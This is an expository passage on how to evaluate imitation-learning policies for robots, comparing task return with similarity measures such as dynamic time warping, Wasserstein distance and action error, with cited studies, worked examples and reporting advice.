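Only the last column shows that LSGAN's attempts to rise onto the hind legs were further from the demonstrations than no movement at all. A policy can also be closer to the demonstrations than a motionless robot and still fail. On the backflip, LSGAN's distance was 7% lower than that of standing still, but LSGAN failed to learn the skill.

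Li and colleagues warn that these distances are not comparable between movements. WASABI's successful backflips are more than twice as far from their demonstrations as a robot that stands still is from the leap it should perform, even though the backflip recordings are less than half as long. A lower distance also may not always mean a better movement, because the robot may be unable to reproduce the demonstrations.

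In separate experiments, Li and colleagues trained simulated experts on handwritten rewards for rising and flipping, then trained both methods on recordings of those experts. WASABI earned more of the task reward than LSGAN on both movements. Return and DTW thus ranked the two methods the same way, though on different training runs and demonstrations. Return also measured the gap between imitator and expert. When its discriminator received only the motion of the robot's body, WASABI scored 0.36 on the backflip, less than half of the expert's 0.77.

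### Joint angles, velocities or positions

A distance also depends on which numbers the time series contains. Joint angles describe a posture regardless of where the figure is standing, but a plain distance treats an error of 0.1 radians the same at every joint. If the foot is 0.9 metres from the hip, this error at the hip moves the foot by about 9 centimetres, while the same error at the ankle hardly moves it.

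Comparing velocities reveals tremors that are barely noticeable in positions. A hand that trembles by 1 centimetre in each direction, ten times a second, is never more than 1 centimetre out of place, but its velocity is wrong by up to 0.63 metres per second. A constant error does not affect velocities, however, so a walker that always leans ten degrees too far forward still has the right velocity at every joint.

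Positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the body are closer to what an observer would notice. They don't measure travel, so a walker that marches on the spot can match one that crosses the room. If the evaluator only subtracts the pelvis position from every other position, the same gait in a different direction counts as an error. Rotating the coordinates with the body removes this error.

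Li and colleagues compared the speed, rotation, tilt and height of the robot's body, nearly the opposite choice, because their recordings contained no information about the legs. They could therefore use the same demonstrations for ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, after adding 0.25 metres to the recorded height. On the wave-like gait, ANYmal's distance was 193, lower than the 247 of Solo 8, the robot that the person had carried. These distances measure only body movement, so a policy could achieve either one with quite different leg movements.

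When a comparison combines quantities with different units, an error of 1 metre in height counts the same as an error of 1 radian per second in rotation speed unless the evaluator rescales the numbers.

### Rankings across 11 simulated bodies

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter in practice in *LocoMuJoCo*. Their software library trains simulated robots and human skeletons to imitate motion-capture recordings. The library logs similarity alongside return because, they argue, return and episode length indicate how long a policy survives, not how closely it follows the reference motion.

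In their main experiment, Al-Hafez and colleagues trained a separate policy for each combination of 11 bodies and 13 short clips of movements such as walking, running and squatting. They used five random seeds per combination, for a total of 715 runs. All runs used PPO with a reward based on DeepMimic, an earlier method that rewards a policy at every step for staying close to a reference clip. They then computed mean Euclidean distance, DTW and Fréchet distance for five quantities: joint angles, joint velocities, and the body-relative positions, orientations and velocities of markers on the head, hands, feet and other body parts.

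For any one quantity, the three measures ranked the 11 bodies almost identically. The main exception was the robot ToddlerBot, which ranked markedly worse on marker orientation under the Fréchet distance. In the five-step example, the choice of measure reversed the ranking only because one copy was late. The DeepMimic reward penalises lateness at every step, so the trained policies probably had few timing errors for DTW to ignore. The measures could agree less on policies that may perform a movement at any time, as in most adversarial imitation.

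The choice of quantity made more difference. Al-Hafez and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Under mean Euclidean distance, the ranking by joint angles had a correlation of about 0.9 with the rankings by marker position and orientation, but only about 0.6 with the two rankings by velocity. With 11 bodies, a correlation of 0.9 means that a body's place in the two rankings differs by 1.4 (root mean square), and a correlation of 0.6 means it differs by 2.8. An evaluator who reports only positions may therefore miss substantial differences in velocity.

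These rankings compare robot bodies rather than learning methods. The bodies differ in their number of joints, among other things, and the measures may agree partly because some bodies have larger errors whichever policy controls them. The experiment provides less evidence about whether the measures would agree on several policies for the same body.

The runs also included rare but severe failures, with final errors 50 to 500 times those of a typical run. Each body had 65 runs, so one run with 100 times the typical error would raise the mean to 2.5 times the typical error, even if all the others were typical. Al-Hafez and colleagues therefore plotted medians over training. The median describes a typical run well but doesn't show how often training fails.

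### When return is itself a similarity measure

A tracking reward measures at each step how closely the policy follows a reference clip. The return therefore depends on both how closely the policy follows the clip and how long it lasts before falling. A policy that earns 0.5 per step for 1,000 steps has the same return as one that earns 1 per step for 500 steps and then falls.

Al-Hafez and colleagues' reason for logging similarity is therefore overstated for their own reward, because its return does depend on how closely the policy tracks the demonstration. In another of their experiments, they trained one policy to follow 40 longer motion-capture clips on a Unitree G1 humanoid, using SuperMimic, a method that learns a model of the simulator and improves the policy inside that model. The policy completed 99.1% of the frames but earned only 67% of the maximum reward. Since it almost always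 survived, imperfect tracking must explain most of the missing reward. A separate distance is still useful because it gives the error in interpretable units and isn't affected by episode length.

This affects how to read their comparison of PPO and GAIL on another humanoid, the Unitree H1. Both methods trained on 12 clips with five seeds each. PPO learned from the tracking reward and GAIL from its discriminator. PPO's training return was about twice GAIL's. PPO's median error was lower by a factor of about 1.8 on joint angles and 1.8 to 2.2 on marker positions and orientations. PPO had the lower error under all three measures.

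Return and similarity agree here, but this is weak evidence that return can generally replace a measure of similarity. Al-Hafez and colleagues do not specify which reward they used to calculate GAIL's plotted return. If it was the discriminator's output, the factor of two compares returns from different rewards and has no clear meaning. If it was the tracking reward, the return already measured similarity, so we would expect it to agree with the distances. Either way, PPO had trained on a reward closely related to the distances in the final test, while GAIL had not. The distances do show that PPO followed the clips more closely. Al-Hafez and colleagues relate this to the difficulty of training a discriminator on complex whole-body movements.

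The comparison of PPO with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC (soft actor-critic), reports only return and episode length. All three algorithms trained on the tracking reward, with 65 runs each on the H1, and SAC also rewarded the policy for varying its actions. Average return was about 1,530 for PPO, 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3. Episodes lasted about 900 to 925 steps for all three.

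PPO's return was 42% higher than TD3's, but their average episode lengths differed by at most 3%, so differences in survival explain very little of the gap. PPO must have earned more reward per step, which means it probably tracked the clips better. But the tracking reward combines several kinds of error, and we can't tell from return alone whether PPO was better on all of them. Al-Hafez and colleagues give this result as one reason for making PPO with the tracking reward their default.

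### Pose and smoothness in NEAR and AMP

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, measured both pose and smoothness, and found that the better method often depended on the measure. They compared NEAR with AMP (adversarial motion priors), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator evaluates pairs of successive states. Instead of a discriminator, NEAR uses a function that scores how closely a pair of successive states resembles the expert's data. It learns this function before the policy starts training, by adding random noise of different strengths to the data. Heavy noise widens the high-scoring region enough to guide the policy early in training, and lighter noise then narrows it around the expert's movements. This move from heavy to light noise during training is called annealing.

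Diwan and colleagues used DTW to measure pose error from the positions of body parts relative to the humanoid's root, a central part of the body. They calculated spectral arc length from the root's path through the world, so it describes the movement of the body as a whole rather than the limbs. The figures below are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Movement | NEAR pose error (m) | AMP pose error (m) | NEAR arc length | AMP arc length | Expert arc length |
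|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | −7.52 ± 1.32 | −8.78 ± 1.04 | −5.40 |
| Running | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | −7.24 ± 1.59 | −9.71 ± 1.54 | −3.79 |
| Left punch | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | −6.87 ± 1.47 | −9.93 ± 3.28 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | −6.60 ± 1.97 | −8.10 ± 1.18 | −12.28 |
| Mummy walk | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | −4.72 ± 1.20 | −13.84 ± 1.12 | −4.71 |
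| Spin kick | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | −5.59 ± 2.26 | −3.16 ± 0.73 | −3.39 |

AMP had the lower pose error in four of the six tasks, while NEAR's arc length was closer to the expert's in four. The two measures rank the methods differently on the punch and the mummy walk.

The mummy walk shows that a good arc length can be misleading. NEAR almost exactly matched the expert's arc length of −4.71, but its average speed was 0.33 ± 0.40 metres per second, compared with 0.73 for the expert and 0.98 ± 0.04 for AMP. NEAR's standard deviation was larger than its mean, so some of its runs probably hardly moved.

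In ordinary walking, AMP and NEAR both had a pose error of 0.51, but AMP walked at 1.87 metres per second and NEAR at 1.25, compared with the expert's 1.31. The pose error didn't reflect AMP's extra speed because it was calculated using dynamic time warping, which removes differences in timing, and positions relative to the body's root, which exclude travel.

Diwan and colleagues started each policy from several thousand poses and kept only the 20 rollouts with the highest reward, so the results describe each policy at its best and may hide frequent failures. They compared each of these rollouts with every expert clip, of which there were 74 for walking. Even a perfect copy of one clip would have a pose error above 0, because it would differ from the other 73.

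Both methods were also trained with an additional reward for walking to a target. NEAR had a lower pose error than AMP, 0.94 ± 0.11 against 1.09 ± 0.13, and a higher task return, 2.75 ± 0.82 against 2.23 ± 0.24. NEAR is better on both measures here, but the difference in return is smaller than the spread across NEAR's runs.

### Adding a task reward to NEAR

Diwan and colleagues also trained NEAR with and without a task reward that gave equal weight to staying up and moving forward. When they included it, they weighted it the same as the learned imitation reward. They tried this both with annealing and with a fixed noise level.

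| Movement and noise | Task reward | Pose error (m) | Arc length | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, fixed | no | 0.49 ± 0.22 | −7.10 ± 1.94 | 1.58 ± 0.38 |
| Walking, fixed | yes | 0.42 ± 0.02 | −8.70 ± 1.20 | 1.25 ± 0.51 |
| Walking, annealed | no | 0.51 ± 0.15 | −7.52 ± 1.32 | 1.25 ± 0.18 |
| Walking, annealed | yes | 0.42 ± 0.02 | −6.11 ± 2.01 | 0.88 ± 0.58 |
| Running, fixed | no | 0.62 ± 0.18 | −6.69 ± 1.85 | 3.48 ± 0.52 |
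| Running, fixed | yes | 0.57 ± 0.04 | −8.61 ± 0.86 | 4.76 ± 0.10 |
| Running, annealed | no | 0.62 ± 0.17 | −7.24 ± 1.59 | 3.52 ± 0.37 |
| Running, annealed | yes | 0.59 ± 0.03 | −8.02 ± 0.57 | 4.86 ± 0.16 |

In walking with fixed noise, the task reward appears to have reduced pose error from 0.49 to 0.42 but moved arc length from −7.1 to −8.7, further from the expert's −5.4. Diwan and colleagues conclude that a task reward improves the pose but makes smoothness, speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) less like the expert's.

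Five runs are too few to establish either change in walking. When two means each come from five runs, the standard error of their difference is √[(s₁² + s₂²)/5], where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. This is 0.10 for pose error, where the means differ by 0.07, and 1.02 for arc length, where they differ by 1.6. A difference usually has to exceed two standard errors, and somewhat more with so few runs, before chance is an unlikely explanation. With annealing, the arc length moved in the opposite direction, from −7.52 to −6.11, closer to the expert.

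In all four comparisons, the task reward made the pose error much more consistent between runs. For walking with fixed noise, the standard deviation of that error fell from 0.22 to 0.02. A reward for staying up and moving forward may have prevented the occasional bad run without changing typical runs much.

Running provides stronger evidence that a task reward can make a policy behave less like the expert. The expert ran at 3.55 metres per second, and NEAR without the task reward came close to this speed at both noise settings. With the task reward, it ran at 4.76 and 4.86 metres per second, more than a third faster than the expert. These increases are more than five times their standard errors. The average pose error fell slightly at both settings, so an evaluator who reported only pose error would have missed the change.

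## Comparing whole distributions of behaviour, and where similarity misleads in turn

Measuring the distance between one rollout and one demonstration works well if the expert performs the task in only one way. Suppose instead that a person steers a cart past an obstacle on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. Let the cart's sideways position be −1 when it passes on the left and +1 when it passes on the right. A policy that passes on the right is at a distance of 2 from a demonstration on the left, even though the expert passes on the right half the time.

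Averaging the distance over all demonstrations, as Diwan and colleagues did with their walking clips, doesn't solve the problem. A policy that picks sides at random, as the expert does, is 0 away from half the demonstrations and 2 from the other half, so it averages 1. A policy that always goes left also averages 1, and so does one that drives straight into the obstacle at position 0, because it is 1 away from every demonstration.

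The distance to the nearest demonstration identifies the collision, but it is 0, a perfect score, for the policy that always goes left. To check whether a policy behaves like the expert overall, an evaluator has to compare all of its behaviour with all of the expert's.

### Action error on the expert's states

Action error compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the states that the expert visited. For N demonstrated states sᵢ with actions aᵢ, and a policy that outputs π(sᵢ), it is

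action error = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Hussenot and colleagues first rescale every action coordinate to between −1 and 1, since a coordinate with large values would otherwise dominate the sum. The calculation needs demonstrations that include actions, but no simulator or robot, because the policy never has to act.

In the obstacle example, let the action be the position at which the cart passes. The policy that drives straight ahead is always off by 1, so its action error is 1. The policy that always goes left is off by 0 half the time and by 2 half the time, so its error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The policy that picks sides exactly as the expert does also has an error of 2, because its choice matches the demonstration's only half the time. The policy that hits the obstacle therefore has the lowest error of the three. Behavioural cloning that minimises squared error would learn to drive into the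 obstacle, because the average of left and right is straight ahead.

### Wasserstein distance between distributions

The Wasserstein distance, which Lazzati and Metelli used to compare distributions of returns, can also compare distributions of state-action pairs. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, explain it as moving earth. Each of the policy's T state-action pairs is a pile of earth of mass 1/T, and each of the expert's D pairs is a hole with capacity 1/D. The distance is the smallest total of mass times distance moved that fills every hole:

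W = min Σᵢ Σⱼ θᵢⱼ · d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here θᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pile i to hole j, and d is the distance between the policy's pair xᵢ and the expert's pair yⱼ. For the policy that always goes left, half the earth has to move from −1 to +1, so W = 0.5 × 2 = 1. For the policy that drives straight, all the earth has to move by 1, so W is also 1. For a policy that picks each side as often as the expert does, W is 0.

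This measure needs rollouts as well as demonstrations, but not the expert's actions, because an evaluator can compare states alone. Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, compare pairs of successive states, which preserves some information about order. A distance between distributions of single states would be 0 for a policy that visited the expert's states in a different order.

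An evaluator should pool the rollouts before calculating the distance. Any single rollout of a perfect copy goes either left or right, so its distance from the pooled demonstrations is 1, and averaging the distances of more rollouts would not reduce this figure.

The result depends heavily on how the evaluator scales the features. Suppose the walker's torso height typically varies by 0.05 metres and its knee speed by 5 radians per second. Ordinary variation in knee speed then counts 100 times as much in a plain Euclidean distance as ordinary variation in height, so a crouch would barely change the distance. Dadashi and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. When they trained policies without this step, return fell significantly on every task except Hopper.

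Dividing by the standard deviation makes the distance very sensitive to features that the expert holds almost constant. If the torso angle has a standard deviation of only 0.001 radians in the demonstrations, an error of 0.01 radians counts as ten standard deviations. This sensitivity is useful if the expert is keeping a tray of drinks level, but not if the angle doesn't matter.

Finding the best way to move the earth is also slow. A rollout of 1,000 steps and 11 demonstrations of the same length give 11 million pairwise distances. Chang and colleagues use the Sinkhorn approximation, which is faster because it spreads each pile over more holes than necessary. More spreading makes the approximation less accurate, so Sinkhorn distances are comparable only if they are computed with the same spreading setting.

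### A classifier that distinguishes policy from expert

An evaluator can also train a classifier to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, then test it on new episodes. This needs the same data as the Wasserstein distance, with enough episodes to keep some for the test. If the two sources supply equal numbers of pairs, the accuracy of an ideal classifier is

accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

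where TV is the total variation distance. When the policy always goes left, the ideal classifier attributes every pass on the right to the expert and every pass on the left to the policy. It is right 75% of the time, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.5.

A real classifier can't beat the ideal one except by luck, so an accuracy of 75% on new data is evidence that the total variation distance is at least 0.5. An accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence of similarity, because the classifier may have missed a difference.

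Rescaling a feature doesn't change the ideal accuracy, because pairs that differ before rescaling still differ afterwards. In practice, a neural network may learn slowly from features with very small values, so standardising them is still sensible.

The classifier's accuracy doesn't show how large a difference is. If a policy passes the obstacle at −0.9 or +0.9, an ideal classifier identifies it every time, just as it identifies the collision. But the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 for this policy and 1 for the collision. Chang and colleagues similarly point out that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure based on the ratio of two probabilities, is not well defined for distributions that don't overlap.

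### A safe pass and a collision at the same distance

Suppose the obstacle covers positions from −0.5 to 0.5, and the reward is 1 for passing it and 0 for hitting it. The table compares five policies with the expert.

| Where the policy passes | Action error | Wasserstein distance | Ideal classifier accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1, equally often | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| −0.9 or +0.9, equally often | 1.81 | 0.1 | 100% | 1 |
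| Always −1 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 1 |
| Always 0 (collision) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Always −3 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 1 |

The policy that always passes on the left, at −1, has the same Wasserstein distance from the expert as the policy that hits the obstacle, but the first has a return of 1 and the second a return of 0. Wasserstein distance does distinguish the policy that always passes on the left from the one that uses both sides, while return doesn't. An evaluator who wants to know whether the cart gets past the obstacle and whether it moves like the expert's therefore needs both measures.

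The last two rows show a rank reversal in which return ranks the policies more sensibly than distance from the expert does. A policy that keeps well clear of the obstacle, at −3, gets past safely, yet it is three times as far from the expert as the policy that collides.

Whether a policy that always goes left is a good imitation depends on why the expert used both sides. The policy loses nothing if the expert's choice was arbitrary, but it misses part of the expert's intent if the expert went right to make room for pedestrians. A test on recorded states that include the pedestrians would then show a high action error whenever a pedestrian was present.

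### Distances between distributions of whole episodes

Comparing state-action pairs can still miss how an expert's choices depend on each other. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures imitation by comparing the probabilities of whole trajectories. If P_E(τ) is the probability that the expert produces trajectory τ, and P_π(τ) the probability that the policy does, its two measures are

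KL divergence = Σ P_E(τ) · ln[P_E(τ) / P_π(τ)]

squared Hellinger distance = Σ [√P_E(τ) − √P_π(τ)]²

Both sums are over all possible trajectories, and they become integrals when movements are continuous. The KL divergence can be infinite, but the squared Hellinger distance is at most 2.

In the earlier coin example, the expert either strides twice or pauses twice, while the imitator tosses a new coin at each step. Their occupancy measures are identical, but the expert produces each of its two trajectories with probability 0.5, and the imitator produces each of those with probability 0.25. The KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.59.

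A small Hellinger distance also guarantees a similar expected return under any reward. The gap in expected return is at most the Hellinger distance times the range of possible returns, so if the squared distance is 0.01, the gap is at most a tenth of that range.

An evaluator who has only demonstrations can't calculate these divergences directly, because the expert's probabilities are unknown. Evaluators usually use the loss on held-out demonstrations instead, which is the average of −ln π(a | s) over the recorded actions. The expected loss, summed over an episode, equals the KL divergence plus an unknown constant that measures the expert's own randomness. A lower expected loss therefore means a lower KL divergence.

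### Reporting a distance where no reward exists

Dadashi and colleagues were early to argue that researchers should report a distance from the expert directly. They called return a proxy that is usually unavailable where people need imitation learning. Their method, PWIL, trains a policy on a reward computed from an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. The bound comes from matching each of the agent's state-action pairs to the nearest expert pairs still available, without waiting for the rest of the episode. In their three-step illustration, this matching gives a total distance of 7, compared with 5 for the best possible matching.

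"Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" compared PWIL with the adversarial method of Kostrikov and colleagues on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. PWIL's final return was higher on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, similar on Walker2d and lower on Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target. Its Wasserstein distance from the expert was lower on Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and Walker2d, similar on HalfCheetah and higher on Reacher. Return and similarity largely agreed, and they never favoured opposite methods on the same task. This is unsurprising, since the experts had trained on the same reward that was used to score the imitators. PWIL also had an advantage on Wasserstein distance because it trains to reduce it.

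One variant of PWIL shows why a measure has to check that the policy covers all of the expert's behaviour. This variant lets any number of the policy's state-action pairs match the same expert pair, so a policy can collect a high reward by staying near a few of the expert's pairs. Return fell significantly with this variant on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. In the obstacle example, a policy that always goes left would get a perfect score under this variant.

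Another experiment used 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door. The learner received only images, so Dadashi and colleagues first trained a network to align videos of the task and measured distances between the network's outputs. They reported both the Wasserstein distance in this learned space and the share of episodes in which the door opened. The policy consistently solved the task. The distance therefore depends on what the network learned to represent as well as on the policy's behaviour.

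### Choosing policies without seeing the reward

Hussenot and colleagues tested whether measures like these could replace return for choosing policies. Their simulated researchers, who selected among many trained policies, tried four substitutes:

- Action error on the demonstrated states.
- State divergence, which is the Wasserstein distance between the states that the policy visits and those in the demonstrations, with every feature standardised.
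- Random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce a fixed random network's output on the expert's states. Large errors during a rollout suggest that the policy has reached states unlike the expert's.
- Imitation return, the total reward that the imitation method itself computes during training.

State divergence worked best for all three imitation methods in the study. When the researchers used it to choose the method as well as its settings, the average return was similar to the expert's on the Gym tasks and even on Adroit, where each method on its own had lost a lot of return.

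Policies selected by action error achieved at least 75% of the expert's return for some combinations of method and task. This criterion also favoured behavioural cloning, even where another method was better. In Hussenot and colleagues' detailed comparison, the policies with the lowest action error were clones, but clearly not the best policies. Cloning trains policies to minimise action error, so a low value partly reflects the training objective. Selecting by random network distillation worked well on the Gym tasks but poorly on Adroit, and selecting by imitation return was usually worse than selecting by action error.

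Another option is to reuse settings that earned a high return on a different task. This worked less well than using state divergence and sometimes failed badly. For adversarial imitation, settings chosen on Hopper earned a normalised return of 1.19 on Hopper but only 0.08 on the door task. Settings chosen on the door task earned 1.04 there.

The researchers treat return as the gold standard and validate each measure by how well it finds policies with high return. If state divergence had correctly rejected a policy that earned a high return by moving unlike the expert, they would have counted this as an error. The results therefore show that similarity can substitute for return on these tasks, but they do not show that it detects problems that return misses.

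All of the study's demonstrations came from trained policies, so it doesn't show how the measures would perform with human experts. Orsini and colleagues found that synthetic demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, which is a reason to test the measures separately on human demonstrations. Human experts may vary more between episodes, which would raise the action error of even a perfect copy, as in the obstacle example.

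### Rising loss and rising reward in Minecraft

In *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020), Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues trained policies on recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools. The goal was to make an iron pickaxe, which takes 11 steps, and the reward came from completing those steps. The policies learned by behavioural cloning, without playing the game. The researchers then measured the loss on held-out recordings and the return over 100 episodes.

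The test loss rose during training, which usually suggests that a model is memorising its training data, but the return kept improving. Different training runs had nearly identical losses, while their returns varied from one saved version to the next. Choosing the version with the lowest test loss would therefore have been a poor way to find the best policy.

Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute the rising loss to the diversity of human play, which makes one person's actions hard to predict from another's. The obstacle example shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy early in training goes left 45% of the time, right 45% and straight into the obstacle 10%. Its expected test loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80, and its return is 0.9. Later, it goes left 95% of the time and right 5%, so it never hits the obstacle. The return has risen to 1, but the loss has risen to 1.52 because the policy gives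 a low probability to half of the expert's choices. The higher loss correctly reflects that the policy's behaviour has become less like the expert's, but not that the policy now always gets past the obstacle.

Compounding errors are another reason test loss and return can disagree, because the test loss covers only situations people reached. Suppose policy A makes a harmless mistake on 10% of steps, such as looking in the wrong direction, and policy B makes a mistake on 1% of steps but cannot recover from it. Policy B agrees with people more often, yet it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. In Minecraft, typical failures included getting stuck underground without the materials to continue.

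### Action error on real and simulated robots

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested action error on a small robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The study compared four types of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling measured the action error of 82 saved policies on 25 held-out demonstrations, and their success in 930 attempts by the real arm.

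Within each type of policy, lower action error went with higher success, but the number of training demonstrations alone predicted success just as well. Among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, action error had no clear relationship with success. When Cowling compared the types at 200 demonstrations, counting two versions of one type separately, the correlation between action error and success was +0.90, so those with lower error generally did worse. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. This reversal may come partly from the measurement, because Cowling scored some policies over longer action sequences than others, and errors grow for actions further into the future.

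In 96% of that version's attempts, the arm never left its resting position. Action error can't reveal this failure, because the arm always moves eventually in a demonstration. The arm wasn't imitating the expert, so action error failed here as a measure of similarity as well as a predictor of success. Comparing the states in the rollouts with those in the demonstrations would have shown the difference.

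Two other types, SmolVLA and π0.5, allow a fairer comparison because Cowling scored them over sequences of the same length. At 200 demonstrations, their action errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among attempts where the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%. For SmolVLA, action error also predicted success well once the arm had started, with a correlation of −0.81.

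*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) tested policies that had an arm move a chess king between named squares, with 1,000 simulated trials per policy. With 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when no policy succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and success had risen to 10%. Action error kept falling but didn't identify the better policies. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 millimetres whether the policy had learned from 100 demonstrations or 10,000, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. Kripner and Straka trained each configuration only once, but the 40-percentage-point gap is far larger than the uncertainty from 1,000 trials.

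They also observed that the policies' paths varied less than those of the human operator or the simulated expert. Neither success rate nor action error would show this loss of variety, but a distance between whole distributions could.

In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) hold that completing a task depends on its physical effects, not on producing a plausible sequence of actions. They give the example of a robot washing a cup, which can carry out every movement successfully and still leave the cup dirty. An evaluator therefore has to check the cup as well as the movements.

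## How to report return and similarity together

An evaluator who checks both the cup and the washing movements has two results, which may favour different policies. It is best to decide how to handle such a conflict before testing any policy, because afterwards it is easy to pick the rule that suits the policy one prefers.

### Stating the aim

The evaluator first has to decide whether the policy should match the expert's result, movements or intent, because this determines which departures from the expert count as errors. Suppose the expert always lands a craft on a pad at position 0, and the test moves the pad to position 5. One policy still lands at 0 and misses the pad, while another lands on the pad at 5. If the evaluator compares absolute landing positions, the policy that misses is at a distance of 0 from the expert, and the policy that lands on the pad is at a distance of 5.

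The demonstrations fit both "land at 0" and "land on the pad", so they cannot show which one the teacher intended. If the teacher meant the pad, the evaluator should give return priority over similarity of position, because copying the position defeats the purpose of landing. The evaluator can also fix the similarity measure by recording positions relative to the pad, which makes the distances 5 for the miss and 0 for the correct landing. Comparing descent speeds can still show whether the craft lands as gently as the teacher's did.

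The same problem occurs in traffic simulation. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) avoids training simulated drivers to minimise their average distance from a recorded path, because a real driver who has drifted into a dangerous situation may not return abruptly to that path.

Similarity should take priority over return when the reward leaves out something the expert cared about, as it does for the walker that carries hot drinks. A departure from the expert's behaviour is justified if the evaluator can name its purpose and check directly that it serves that purpose. Landing on the moved pad meets this standard, but a faster gait doesn't until someone has measured how much the walker spills.

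### Choosing and scaling the similarity measure

An evaluator who tries many measures will probably find one that supports any given conclusion. Suppose two policies are equally good imitations, and each of five independent measures is equally likely to rank either one higher. The probability that at least one measure ranks a particular policy higher is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Choosing the measure in advance prevents this. For the walker with the drinks, torso tilt and speed would be sensible choices, but dynamic time warping would discard the speed.

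Ideally, the similarity measure should also differ from the policy's training objective, so action error is a poor choice for a behavioural clone. For GAIL, an evaluator could train a new classifier on rollouts that the original discriminator was not trained on.

A learner with a different body may be unable to match the expert on every measure. If its legs are half as long and it copies the expert's joint angles at the same rhythm, its strides are half as long and it walks half as fast. To keep up, it has to step twice as often or change the angles. If the learner has to keep pace with people, matching the expert's speed should take priority over matching its joint angles, because the expert chose those angles for longer legs. The joint angles should take priority if the purpose is to reproduce the look of the gait, as in animation.

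A raw distance means little without reference points. The evaluator can rescale it in the same way as return:

scaled similarity = (D_random − D_policy) / (D_random − D_expert)

D_policy is the policy's average distance from the demonstrations, D_random is the same distance for a random policy, and D_expert is the average distance between separate demonstrations by the same expert. If these distances are 72, 200 and 40, the scaled similarity is (200 − 72)/(200 − 40) = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the policy is as close to the demonstrations as they are to each other, so there is little reason to aim for a smaller distance.

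For a distance between whole distributions, the evaluator can split the demonstrations in half and measure the distance between the halves. The policy's sample should be the same size as each half, because small samples tend to inflate the Wasserstein distance. If the learner's body differs from the expert's, the policy may be unable to reach D_expert. A controller trained only to track the demonstrations with the learner's body gives a more realistic reference.

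Scaling does not correct an unsuitable measure. In the obstacle example, the policy that hits the obstacle is 1 away from every demonstration, and two demonstrations are also 1 apart on average. Average distance therefore gives this policy a perfect scaled similarity of 1, but the Wasserstein distance does not.

Using the expert as a reference also assumes that the expert is worth copying. If the demonstrator occasionally stumbles, a policy that never stumbles is less similar to the demonstrations but closer to what the demonstrator intended. The evaluator can exclude the stumbles from the comparison but should still compare the rest of the gait. Normalised return also makes an imitator of a poor expert look better than it is, so the report should include the raw return and, where possible, the return of a stronger policy.

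### Results for each training run

Return and similarity should come from the same rollouts of the same saved policy. Suppose two of four training runs produce policies that always walk, with a return of 1 and a similarity of 1, and the other two produce policies that always hop, with a return of 1.2 and a similarity of 0. The average return is 1.1 and the average similarity is 0.5, which suggests a policy that hops half the time. Only the separate results for each run show that none of the four policies does this.

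Each result also needs a measure of uncertainty. *Reliably compare algorithm performance*, a tutorial for the `imitation` library, uses a permutation test. The test repeatedly shuffles the episode returns of two policies and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. The tutorial cloned a good and a poor CartPole expert and ran each clone for ten episodes. The clone of the good expert averaged 127.6 points and the clone of the poor one 98.6, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. One lucky episode of 253 points accounts for much of the uncertainty. In another comparison, a difference of only 13 points between the good expert and its clone was significant because the returns varied less.

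The tutorial warns against treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two policies are equal. To show that an imitator matches its expert, the evaluator should choose a margin in advance, such as 0.05 on normalised return, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The evaluator should test similarity the same way.

These tests compare particular trained policies. Claims about a learning method need several training runs with different random seeds, with each run, rather than each episode, counted as one observation. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) is a useful model for presenting such results. It reports normalised return with 95% intervals from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating the average. It also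 plots return against measures of how easily a person could follow the policy's calculations, with intervals on both axes.

For some results, Kohler and colleagues report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. It is less sensitive to outliers but would hide the rare, severe failures that Al-Hafez and colleagues found in motion tracking. Plotting every run as a separate point shows these failures.

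### Watching the suspicious rollouts

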